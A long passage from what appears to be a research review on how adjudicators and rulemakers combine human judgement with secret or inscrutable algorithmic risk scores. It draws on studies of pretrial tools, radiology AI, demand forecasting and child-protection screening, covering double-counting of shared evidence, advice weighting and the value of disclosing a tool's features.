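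A model with visible weights, however, gives them a scale. Rudin (2021) describes 2HELPS2B, a seizure-risk score built by machine learning that doctors can add up by hand. A previous seizure counts for 1 point, and brief rhythmic discharges, a pattern in the brain's electrical activity, count for 2. A total of 2 points means a risk of 26.9 percent, 3 points 50.0 percent and 4 points 73.1 percent. Suppose a patient has only those two findings, for a total of 3. If the doctor discovers that the "previous seizure" was a faint, she can subtract a point and get 26.9 percent. If she knows of a danger sign that isn't on the list and considers it about as predictive as a previous seizure, she can add a point and get 73.1 percent. This is still a judgement, and it assumes that the new sign doesn't largely repeat the findings already counted, but she knows what she is adjusting. According to Rudin,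 the score is just as accurate as black-box models.

An adjudicator may also need to correct mistakes in the data. Staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. Rudin calculates in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that a 1 percent error rate per factor gives a 75 percent chance of at least one mistake. She cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A doctor can check a six-item score at a glance, and an adjudicator could check a longer form if she had the completed copy. This would help even if the model were inscrutable, though she could not tell which mistakes mattered.

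Developers sometimes offer a separate, simpler model as an explanation of a complex one. Rudin objects that such a model can closely match the original's predictions while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race. This is a serious weakness for an adjudicator who wants to avoid counting a fact twice, because the explanation may include a fact that the tool never used.

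### What each scheme requires

An adjudicator or rulemaker might need five levels of knowledge about a tool, from nothing at all to the reasons for a particular score. Opacity affects the levels differently:

- Error rates are available for any tool if the agency keeps records of scores and outcomes.
- The feature list, together with the outcome variable, is available for an inscrutable tool but not for a secret one.
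- The weight of each feature is available only if the model is open and simple. In a complex model, a feature has no single weight, because its effect depends on the other features.
- The reasons for a particular score are available only if the weights are, although an approximate explanation or a second run of the tool may provide part of them.

The table shows which of these each scheme requires. The "secret" column assumes that the developer withholds even the feature list, and the "inscrutable" column assumes full disclosure. A tool that is both secret and inscrutable has the limits in both columns.

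| Scheme | Adjudicator needs | Rulemaker needs | Works if secret? | Works if inscrutable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight average | Nothing | Error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian pooling | Nothing | Calibration, base rate and correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Human rating as input | Nothing for a full rating; feature list for a rating of what the tool lacks | Past ratings and outcomes | With a full rating, if the developer trains the model | Yes |
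| Both must agree | Nothing | Error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Either suffices | Nothing | Error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Third reader | Nothing for a fresh assessment; reasons for the score when reviewing it | Error rates | With a fresh assessment | With a fresh assessment |
| Binding threshold, discretion below | Nothing above the line; same as advisory below it | Error rates | Fully above the line only | Fully above the line only |
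| Presumption with exceptions | Nothing | Feature list, to choose the exceptions | For decisive exceptions | For decisive or unlisted facts |
| Advisory score | Feature list, weights and reasons for this score | Error rates | For decisive facts | For decisive or unlisted facts |
| One-way override | Same as advisory | Error rates | For decisive facts | For decisive or unlisted facts |
| Human-set bounds | Nothing for a bound she is sure of; otherwise reasons for the score | Error rates | With firm bounds | With firm bounds |
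| Division of cases | Nothing, if she decides without the score | Error rates by type of case | Yes | Yes |
| Division of criteria | Outcome variable and feature list | Outcome variable and feature list | No | Yes |

The schemes that work with any tool fix the score's effect before anyone sees the case. Campagner and colleagues define their rules using only the human's verdict and the AI's, so a rulemaker can apply them without knowing how the tool works. The two extreme rules always follow the human or always follow the AI. Rules of this kind may still be inaccurate. Under their baseline assumptions, Campagner and colleagues can guarantee only that a rule that keeps the verdict when the human and the AI agree will be right in more than a quarter of cases. To choose a good rule, the rulemaker needs to know the error rates of both and have some idea of how often they make the same mistakes.

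The table includes "unlisted facts" because a feature list restores some of the adjudicator's discretion even when the model is inscrutable. If nothing on the list records who lives in the house, the screener knows that the score doesn't directly reflect the partner's departure and can adjust for it. She can't be entirely sure that the score leaves it out, because his departure may have changed something that is on the list, such as an address.

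A one-way override requires the same knowledge as an advisory score, but limits the damage when the adjudicator lacks it. If screeners may only raise scores, counting a fact twice can cause false alarms but not misses. With human-set bounds, a screener who caps the probability at 0.65 claims that no evidence the tool has could justify a higher figure. She can safely claim this if she knows something close to decisive. Otherwise, her cap may discard good evidence she has never seen.

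To divide the criteria with a tool, an adjudicator must know what the tool predicts, but not how it weighs its features. Suppose the tool rates how likely harm is and a screener rates how serious it would be. A tool that predicts removal from the home may give higher scores when the likely harm is severe, because severe harm makes removal more likely. Severity would then count twice in the grid, once in each rating.

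### Human judges are black boxes too

A common reply to complaints about opaque tools is that human adjudication is often opaque too, and that judges may construct their reasons after deciding. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), a law article that defends human adjudication, calls this the realist objection. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on research into people's illusion that they understand human decision-makers better than they understand algorithms. The researchers argue that demanding more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from people may harm social welfare. The magazine responds that "more accurate" is an important qualifier and that the public needs clear evidence of it in each field.

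Legal scholars have had a similar argument about whether people have a right to a human decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) counts "Arguments from Explanation" among the strongest arguments for human decisions, but offers a reason to doubt them. These arguments hold that machines can't give the necessary kind of explanation. In a podcast about the article, Frazier and Cox (2026) point out that judges also struggle to explain their decisions, particularly when they are unsure what they ought to do.

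Strandburg thinks the reply misses the point. The law requires officials to give reasons because their minds are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. The reasons have to justify the decision in terms that other people can check, but the law doesn't expect them to be an accurate account of the official's thoughts.

The reply does establish that the problem of overlap isn't peculiar to machines. Suppose a supervisor puts a child's risk at 80 percent, and a colleague also says 80 percent but refuses to explain. She faces the same choice between 80 and 98.5 percent as she would with an opaque tool. But she can usually ask her colleague whether he knew that the partner had moved out, and he can answer from memory, without insight into his own reasoning. His account of how much the fact influenced him would be less reliable, but knowing whether he had it at all would resolve much of her difficulty.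 She can't learn even that from a secret tool's score. Pointing out that humans are opaque therefore doesn't help her combine the score with her own judgement.

### Past outcomes can supply the weights

A better reply is that an agency can measure overlap without looking inside the tool. The 80 and 98.5 percent figures are frequencies, so the agency can find past cases in which the tool and the screener both gave 80 percent and count how many of the children were in danger. In the invented caseload with independent evidence, it would find 1,280 out of 1,300.

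Alur and colleagues made such a comparison among emergency patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score. For most scores, physicians' decisions still predicted which patients would do badly. This held for high-risk patients with scores from 6 to 11 and for patients just above and below 2, the recommended threshold for admission. The comparison would have worked the same way if the formula had been secret.

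Strandburg's argument doesn't rule out giving human judgement some weight alongside an opaque score. With enough data, a rulemaker can estimate the weights for an average or the correlation for Bayesian pooling, and adjudicators can apply the result without understanding the tool. But an adjudicator can't easily work out from the data how to treat a particular case.

Suppose that in half of the 10,000 referrals the screener relies on the same records as the tool, and in the other half she relies on an independent source, the phone call. In the first half, both estimate an 80 percent chance of danger for 1,000 children, of whom 800 are in danger. In the second half, both give that estimate for 650 children, of whom 640 are in danger. If the agency counted the two halves together, it would find 1,440 of 1,650 children in danger, or 87 percent. That figure is too high for the first group, where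 the rate is 80 percent, and too low for the second, where it is 98 percent. For common kinds of evidence, the agency could fix this by asking screeners to record what they relied on and counting the groups separately, but it will never have a group of past cases for every unusual fact.

The method also needs data on outcomes, which past decisions often make impossible to observe. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have fled. Alur and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and focus on tasks where the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a doctor's decision to admit a patient doesn't change how severe the patient's condition already was, though it may change the treatment.

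Weights can also go out of date. *Generalizability* (Nay and Strandburg, 2021) calls a tool generalizable to the extent that its outputs are as correct in new cases as they were on the data used to create it, and argues that whether it generalizes well enough depends on how people use it. Whether a weight learned from past cases still works in new ones also depends on how people use the tool. If screeners begin to look at the score before forming their own view, their judgements will share more evidence with it, and the old weights will count that evidence twice.

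### An accurate opaque tool under a fixed rule

A rulemaker might accept that adjudicators can't sensibly depart from an opaque score and conclude that they shouldn't be allowed to. If the opaque tool is more accurate than a transparent one, applying it mechanically may produce fewer errors than letting people override the transparent one.

Whether a transparent tool with human overrides makes fewer errors than a more accurate opaque tool depends on the size of the accuracy gap and the quality of the overrides. Suppose the opaque tool makes 140 errors in 1,000 cases and the transparent one makes 160. Adjudicators who override the transparent tool in 100 cases will beat the opaque tool only if their justified overrides outnumber their mistaken ones by more than 20, so more than 60 of the 100 must be right. This is a demanding standard, since most overrides were mistaken in four of the seven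 clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable. Transparency gives adjudicators the information they need to override well, but doesn't ensure that they will.

The comparison leaves out a transparent tool under a fixed rule, which would also avoid mistaken overrides. The opaque tool is better only if it is more accurate. Strandburg says that inscrutable models often fit the training data better, because a more complicated model can always fit it more closely. That doesn't guarantee better predictions in new cases. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful recorded facts. When she worked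 on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved performance much more, because it revealed errors in the data. She also reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. The argument for the opaque tool is therefore more convincing for X-rays than for bail, where a rulemaker may be able to get both accuracy and transparency.

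Discretion can also work better than calculations of overlap would suggest. *Better Together?* found that outcomes improved when child-protection workers had access to the scores, even though they did not focus their investigations on children with higher scores. Instead, they used other information to make better choices. They may have benefited from the score without calculating a combined probability. But the comparison was with workers who lacked the tool, so it doesn't show that workers with the scores did better than a fixed rule would have.

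Where the opaque tool is more accurate, the reply supports Strandburg's claim about feasibility, because it recommends a fixed rule, which people can apply without understanding the tool. But under a fixed rule nobody can act on Professor Glotz's broken leg. A rulemaker may be tempted to add a human reviewer to catch such cases. That can lead to what *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the MABA-MABA trap, in which policymakers insert a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A reviewer with general discretion over an opaque score would be in the same position as the judge who can't check her inclination. Letting the reviewer override the score only on near-certain facts would avoid most of that difficulty.

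A fixed rule also commits the agency to the tool's measure of success. Frazier and Cox object that promising people a "better decision", whether by a human or a machine, assumes we know what "better" means. A judge with discretion who knows that a pretrial tool predicts arrests rather than serious crimes can allow for the difference, but under a fixed rule only the rulemaker can do so.

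## How do people weight a score left to their discretion, and does explaining it help?

Under an advisory scheme, the adjudicator decides how much the score counts, and she probably never puts a number on it. An experimenter can calculate the number by asking for her estimate before and after she sees the score. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

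A screener who starts at 0.40, sees a score of 0.70 and settles on 0.55 has given the score a weight of 0.5. If she had stayed at 0.40 the weight would be 0, and if she had adopted 0.70 it would be 1. The calculation needs her first estimate because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, someone whose final answer is close to the model's may have moved a long way to reach it or may have been there already.

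We can't tell whether someone used a score well just from the weight she gave it, because the right weight depends on how accurate the score is and how much it overlaps with what she already knows. Researchers therefore also check whether people became more accurate and whether they did better than the tool alone.

### Laypeople and a pretrial risk tool

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from 500 whom courts had released before trial, and predicted the chance that each would be arrested or miss a court date. The profiles gave the defendant's age, type of offence, previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, race and gender. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the predictions of a tool that Green and Chen had built using all of these facts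 except race and gender.

Each prediction's mark was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so answering 50 percent every time would give an average of 0.75. People without the score averaged 0.756, only slightly more. People with the score averaged 0.786, and the tool alone would have averaged 0.807. At a threshold of 50 percent, the false alarm rates were 17.7, 14.8 and 10.1 percent respectively. Seeing the score therefore helped, but people would have done better by copying it.

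Green and Chen compared the two groups and calculated that the score had an average influence of 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that people adopted it. This was too low, because the participants had almost no information beyond what the tool used, though it would be a reasonable compromise in most jobs. The ten people who said they had followed the score completely earned 0.81, and the nine who said they had ignored it earned 0.77.

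Participants also weighted the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the average prediction of people who hadn't seen it, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was nearly the same (0.61 and 0.60). Participants set their prediction above the score for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants, and below it for 29 and 37 percent. People can make different predictions about two defendants with the same score because they choose when to follow it.

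Some of this difference came from counting facts twice. Participants tended to go above the score when a defendant had more previous arrests and convictions or had missed court before, although the tool had already counted these facts. Black defendants had longer records on average, so the double-counting raised predictions about them more. Once Green and Chen accounted for such facts, race was not significantly related to departures from the score. However, it still affected how strongly people followed a score that was higher than they would have expected.

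Other experiments suggest there is no typical weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with Green and Chen's, which measures how far participants moved their predictions, but it is low however it is interpreted. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* summarises research by Jennifer Logg, who found that people with no information about a prediction's quality follow it more when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. But experiments in 2015 and 2017 found that people rely less on an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

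*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a "scarcity effect", in which people respond more to an algorithm's advice when they receive it less often. Advice can also change the judgements people make before they see it. Participants who got no advice predicted a risk of exactly zero 10.5 percent of the time, which the algorithm never did. In one treatment with advice, participants learned to avoid zero and predicted it only about 2 percent of the time. Whether or not zero was a sensible answer, their own judgements had become more like the algorithm's, so someone writing a rule to combine the two would have less independent evidence to work with.

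### Radiologists who count the same image twice

Green and Chen's participants had little to add to the score, but professionals often have much to add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists combined what they knew with an AI tool's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford University's hospital and estimated the probability of various conditions. They received the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes, none of which the AI had used.

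Every radiologist worked under all four experimental conditions. Some read the same patients several times with different information, and in one version of the experiment they waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's answer. No definitive test exists for most of the medical conditions they assessed, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how close an estimate was to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

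The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved an average of 18 percent closer to the AI's, so they were plainly paying attention to it, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the experts' opinion, which shows that the radiologists had useful private information.

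Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's prediction helped radiologists when it gave a condition a very low probability, and harmed their performance when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, and harmed the performance of those who were already confident that the condition was absent. Extra information can't make people perform worse on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly.

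To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

log odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds from own reading

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should move the odds. Someone who combines it correctly with her own reading gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own reading (d), and counts only the evidence that her reading doesn't already contain. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI's evidence. In the best-fitting version of the model, they also treated all of the AI's evidence as new, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

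Underweighting alone would have done no harm. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to change her mind when she should, but any change she does make will be an improvement. Neglecting the overlap is more dangerous because it can move her in the wrong direction.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 10 percent of patients have some condition. A radiologist looks at a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 60 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. Whether she should raise or lower her estimate depends on how much the two readings overlap. If they are independent, the AI's figure is further evidence of disease, because it is three times the base rate, and the pooled probability is 85 percent. If both are judging the same shadow, the AI's lower figure suggests that the shadow is less worrying than she thought. With a correlation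 of 0.8, the correction for equally good sources gives 50 percent, so she should lower her estimate. A radiologist who ignored the overlap and used the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found would raise it to 67 percent.

The real radiologists did much the same. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they gave higher estimates on average with it than without it, although the correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also found that in cases where ignoring the overlap should lead radiologists the wrong way, the AI moved their estimates an average of 4 percentage points further from the experts' opinion. In cases where ignoring the overlap should lead them in the right direction and not too far, it moved their estimates about 10 points closer.

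So persuading radiologists to trust the AI more wouldn't be enough. In the invented case, giving the AI's evidence full weight without allowing for the overlap moves the estimate from 67 to 85 percent, which is further from the right answer. Giving it too little weight was a mistake, but it limited the error caused by ignoring the overlap.

CheXpert, the AI tool in the experiment, dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably be more accurate. Its evidence would still overlap with the radiologist's, because both would be reading the same X-ray. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

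### Dividing the cases instead

For each level of the AI's prediction, Agarwal and colleagues compared the errors and cost of having the AI decide alone, the radiologist decide alone, or the radiologist decide with the AI's help. For most patients, one of the first two was best. The AI's predictions cost practically nothing, so the only reason to withhold them from radiologists is that radiologists misuse them. Agarwal and colleagues find that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, having them decide with the AI's help would be best for many more patients.

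Anyone designing a deferral scheme must therefore also decide whether to show the score to the person who receives a deferred case. The harm occurred when the AI was uncertain, and a deferral scheme would naturally pass on those cases, so a hospital that attached the score to them would be showing it where it did the most harm.

A formula might do better still. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided reading, the combination ranked a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it 88 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the AI alone. This modest gain is somewhat overstated, because they tested the formula on the same cases they used to fit it. But the radiologists who weighed the AI's predictions for themselves showed no gain.

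People who know that a formula will use their estimate may report it strategically, a practical problem that Agarwal and colleagues leave for future research. A radiologist who expects the formula to dilute her view could report that a diagnosis is 99 percent likely when she believes it is 80 percent likely. The formula's weights would then be wrong, because the hospital had estimated them from honest reports.

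### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

A person who gives the score the right weight on average could still combine it badly with their own judgement by using that weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and hardly change the weights when they have information the algorithm lacks.

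Giving a score the same weight every time can mean relying on it too much when you have information it lacks, and too little when you don't. For example, software predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product, and the planner forecasts 120. In the first week she has no private information and her forecast is just a worse guess, so the best forecast is 100. In the second week both forecasts are unchanged, but she knows about a promotion that the software doesn't account for, which will add 30 units, so the best forecast is 130. If she averages the two forecasts each week, she predicts 110, which is 10 too high in the first week and 20 too low in the second. No fixed weight would be right in both weeks.

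Balakrishnan and colleagues found this habit in an online experiment in which people saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. It increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. The participants weren't professional planners, and a number of units is easier to adjust than a risk of harm. Still, the finding matters for any advisory scheme, because private information is the usual reason for giving a person discretion. If adjudicators average by habit, a rulemaker gets roughly the result of a fixed-weight formula, but with less consistency and without the overrides she hoped for.

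A person who uses a constant weight makes a different error from the radiologists, who counted shared evidence as if it were private. She gives her private evidence no more weight than her ordinary guess. Both errors would be easier to avoid if people knew what the score already contained, so the natural next step is to tell them.

### Telling people which facts the tool uses

An agency could disclose at least four things about a tool: which facts it uses, how it weighs them, why it gave this particular score, and how reliable it is on cases like this one. People often call all four "transparency", but they are different kinds of information, and an agency may be able to provide one and not another.

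Telling people which inputs an algorithm uses is the form of explanation with the best evidence behind it. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people this information, which they call feature transparency, and prediction error fell by 25 percent although the algorithm itself remained a black box. The participants became better at telling when to depart from it. For example, a planner who expects a promotion to add 30 units to demand can check whether the promotion is among the software's inputs. If it is, she should leave the forecast alone, and if it isn't, she should add the 30 units.

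This is encouraging for agencies with opaque tools, since they can still disclose which features the tools use. It also partly answers Strandburg's worry about discretion, at least for facts that are clearly on or off the list of features.

Telling the radiologists what information the AI used wasn't enough to make them weight its predictions correctly. Before they began, Agarwal and colleagues told them that the AI used only the chest X-ray, in effect a feature list with one item, and they had to pass a comprehension test. They still counted the X-ray twice, and having the clinical history, which they knew the AI lacked, didn't help them use its predictions any better. All the radiologists received the same briefing, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

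The difference probably comes from the kind of information involved. The software's forecast either includes a promotion or doesn't, but a person's impression of a shadow partly overlaps with the AI's prediction, because the AI analysed the same shadow in its own way. When evidence is shared like this, a list of features doesn't show how much the two overlap.

### Showing how the tool weighs them, and why it gave this score

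Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, tested a much fuller explanation. The study recruited people on Mechanical Turk who worked in management or sales, or were students hoping to, and kept 230 after exclusions. Each reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for three food products. The sales data came from Walmart. Participants could adjust the forecasts before signing them off, and earned a bonus for any improvement.

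One group saw only the forecast. A second also saw how the model had built it from the general level of sales, the time of year, the day of the week and any special events. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, the model started from 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which makes about 70. A third group could also redraw these components. The explanation covered both how the model weighs the facts in general and why it gave a particular forecast, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

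| Interface | Share of forecasts adjusted | Size of adjustments | Error compared with the model's | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Components shown | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components adjustable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

Adjustment size is the total change divided by the change that would have made the forecast perfect. An error above 1 means people made the forecast worse.

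Both explanations led people to adjust less. Neither made the final forecasts significantly more accurate, and in all three groups the average adjustment made the forecast worse. People who could change the components adjusted the fewest forecasts, but their changes were sometimes enormous, because redrawing one line alters every day's forecast. They also reported understanding the model less well than the other groups did. People who had seen no explanation were the most satisfied and rated their own understanding highest. Feddersen suspects that seeing the components made people realise how much they didn't understand.

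Some of the difference may come from who took part. The version without explanations was quicker to finish, so it paid more per hour. Feddersen thinks experienced workers may have picked it and adjusted more to try to earn the bonus.

More importantly, the participants had no information that the model lacked, so approving the forecasts unchanged was nearly always best, but the bonus encouraged them to adjust. Feddersen describes the design as a worst case for this reason. The experiment shows that an explanation can discourage pointless changes. It doesn't test whether people use an explanation to check if the model has already accounted for what they know, which is what an adjudicator most needs one for. For example, a manager who wants to add 40 units for Memorial Day can see from the components that the model has already added 43. The screener with the opaque score of 0.70 couldn't make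 this check. An experiment would have to give people private information to find out whether they make it when they can.

People did improve the forecast for one product, which was visibly too low next to a graph of its past sales. So they could catch a large error when they had something to compare the forecast with. A judge looking at a risk score usually has no such graph. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people struggled to detect an algorithm's mistakes in various conditions.

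Fuller explanations can also reduce trust. In experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2022), mentioned in Feddersen's review, people who learned how an algorithm worked could find it too simple and stop trusting it. That would be unfortunate with a tool like Burgess's, which was simple and predicted well.

### Saying how reliable the score is

If people weight a score badly because they misjudge its accuracy, telling them its error rate might help. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023) reports a small experiment that varied an algorithm's reliability and whether people knew its error rates. Neither made a significant difference to people's confidence in the algorithm's decisions, which was high throughout. But the groups had only about 15 people each, too few to rule out a useful effect, and a result about confidence doesn't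 show whether people's decisions became more accurate.

Using a tool is no substitute for being told how accurate it is. Green and Chen's participants rated the tool's accuracy after judging 25 defendants, and their ratings had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been on those defendants. The more confident participants were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions had been.

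Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists how the AI performed on various conditions and how that compared with radiologists in earlier research, and showed them 50 examples of its output. Only 16 percent of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Yet the radiologists gave its evidence a quarter of the weight it deserved, so a good opinion of a tool evidently isn't enough to make people weight it correctly.

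The AI's probability also gave the radiologists some idea of how reliable it was in each case, since a prediction of 2 percent is much more certain than one of 45 percent. They still did worse with the uncertain predictions than without them. They had no comparison between their own performance and the AI's on similar cases. Donahue and colleagues' condition implies that the gain from combining the two comes from knowing where each is better.

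Two analyses cited by Agarwal and colleagues examine which radiologists gain more from the AI. Martin's, from 2026, fits this view, finding that those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gain more. The other, by Yu and colleagues in 2024, finds that experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who will gain. Martin's finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling people their own error rates would help. But an agency that keeps records could easily try it, even with a tool that is both secret and inscrutable.

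### Asking only for what the tool doesn't know

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues instead changed what people had to do. They steered people towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, rather than averaging the two predictions. Prediction error fell by 34 percent, the largest improvement of any treatment in these experiments.

The planner would start from the software's forecast of 100 units and ask herself how much to add for the promotion, instead of estimating total sales. In the first week she would add nothing, so her worse guess of 120 would never enter the forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves, in simplified models, that asking people for an adjustment is more accurate than asking for a complete forecast, because any human forecast contains some random error.

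Requiring reasons may have a similar effect. Feddersen's review describes a 2000 experiment by Goodwin in which people had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful adjustments and kept making the beneficial ones. A presumption with listed exceptions imposes a similar requirement, since the adjudicator must name a fact before departing from the score.

These methods assume that people can recognise good private information, but they can't always. In another experiment (Goodwin and colleagues, 2011), participants kept acting on rumours about future sales that were right only 62.5 percent of the time and didn't include the size of the change. In an older experiment, business students quickly learned to discount rumours that turned out to be false. But the students could see the outcomes, while a screener who closes a file may never learn whether the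 caller was telling the truth.

The methods also depend on people knowing what the tool has counted. If the tool is secret, asking people for their private information may encourage the double-counting that the question is meant to prevent. The feature list and the narrower question work best together.

### How far the results apply to judges

Most of these participants were laypeople, and judges might do better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to algorithmic advice, and the laboratory studies they describe relied largely on lay participants recruited online.

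Laboratory tasks are also tidier than courtroom decisions. Participants see a few facts, all relevant and presented the same way for every defendant. A judge must deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's demeanour, some of which is private information and some noise. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the Mechanical Turk workers who did about as well as COMPAS had learned after each prediction whether they were right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback, which judges seldom get.

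Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions made without a risk tool. A simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, although judges say they consider many more. If judges treat a risk score as they treat other facts, it could become one of the two factors or have no effect. If the two factors are the charge and the criminal record, which most risk tools also use, a judge's own assessment will overlap heavily with the score before she gives it any weight.

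## How does opacity limit the people who write the rules?

If adjudicators weight scores badly when left to themselves, rulemakers can reduce their discretion or design it better. To do that, rulemakers have to decide which criteria the tool will assess, anticipate the cases that might go wrong, choose a combination scheme, tell adjudicators how to apply it, and revise it when it fails. They can do only some of this without understanding how the tool reaches its scores.

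### Choosing which criteria to automate

The first decision requires the least understanding of the tool. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, argues that machine learning predicts well but is poorly suited to making value judgements or choosing between witnesses' accounts. Whether an employer punished a worker for union activity is a question about what happened, so testimony and documents matter more than correlations. The last step of a US disability claim is closer to a prediction, because it depends on whether the economy has enough jobs for someone of the claimant's age, education and physical capacity.

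Rulemakers can sort criteria in this way if they know what the tool predicts and which facts it uses, but they may not know this if the tool is secret. Inscrutability causes a different problem, because rulemakers who adopt a model they can't follow don't know whether it relies on a correlation that makes no intuitive sense. Bell doubts that people would accept a law based on such a correlation, even if it predicted well. Strandburg adds that rulemakers may be too optimistic about automation because it cuts costs, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the choice.

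### Reading a rule before anyone applies it

In 1960 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred airlines from using pilots aged 60 or over, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell points out that many pilots over 60 had a much lower risk than many younger ones. Anyone who read the rule could see this problem by imagining how it would apply to particular pilots. It would ground a very fit 61-year-old for no good reason and let a 45-year-old with heart disease fly.

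Strandburg describes this kind of reading as one of two ways ordinary systems cope with cases that a rule handles badly. The other is the adjudicator's discretion, which inscrutability also restricts. Rulemakers who read one clause of an ordinary rule learn about every case it covers, but if they test an imaginary case on an inscrutable model, they learn only about that case. Even a model with 46 yes-or-no features has about 70 trillion possible combinations of inputs, so testing cases one at a time works only if someone already suspects where the trouble is.

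Techniques that approximate a model's workings can help people find its mistakes. Strandburg describes a model that distinguished wolves from dogs in its training photographs but failed on a larger set. Nearly all the wolves in the training photographs were standing in snow, so the model was using snow to identify them. After seeing an approximate explanation, almost everyone recognised the problem. But this pattern was common in the photographs, and Strandburg expects mistakes about uncommon cases to be harder to find.

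### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The asthma error that Strandburg describes shows what people can learn from a readable model, though the original events differed slightly from her short account. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a large research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

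The most accurate models were neural networks, the family that includes today's deep learning models. On one dataset, when comparing a randomly chosen patient who died with one who survived, a neural network ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86 percent of the time. The figure for logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each feature a weight, was 77 percent. Another method produced written rules, which were less accurate than the networks but easy to read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

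The pattern was real, but it came from the intensive care these patients had usually received. Sending them home because of their low scores would have taken away the care that made the scores low.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned that asthma was protective. They could have repaired this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and been scored as low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

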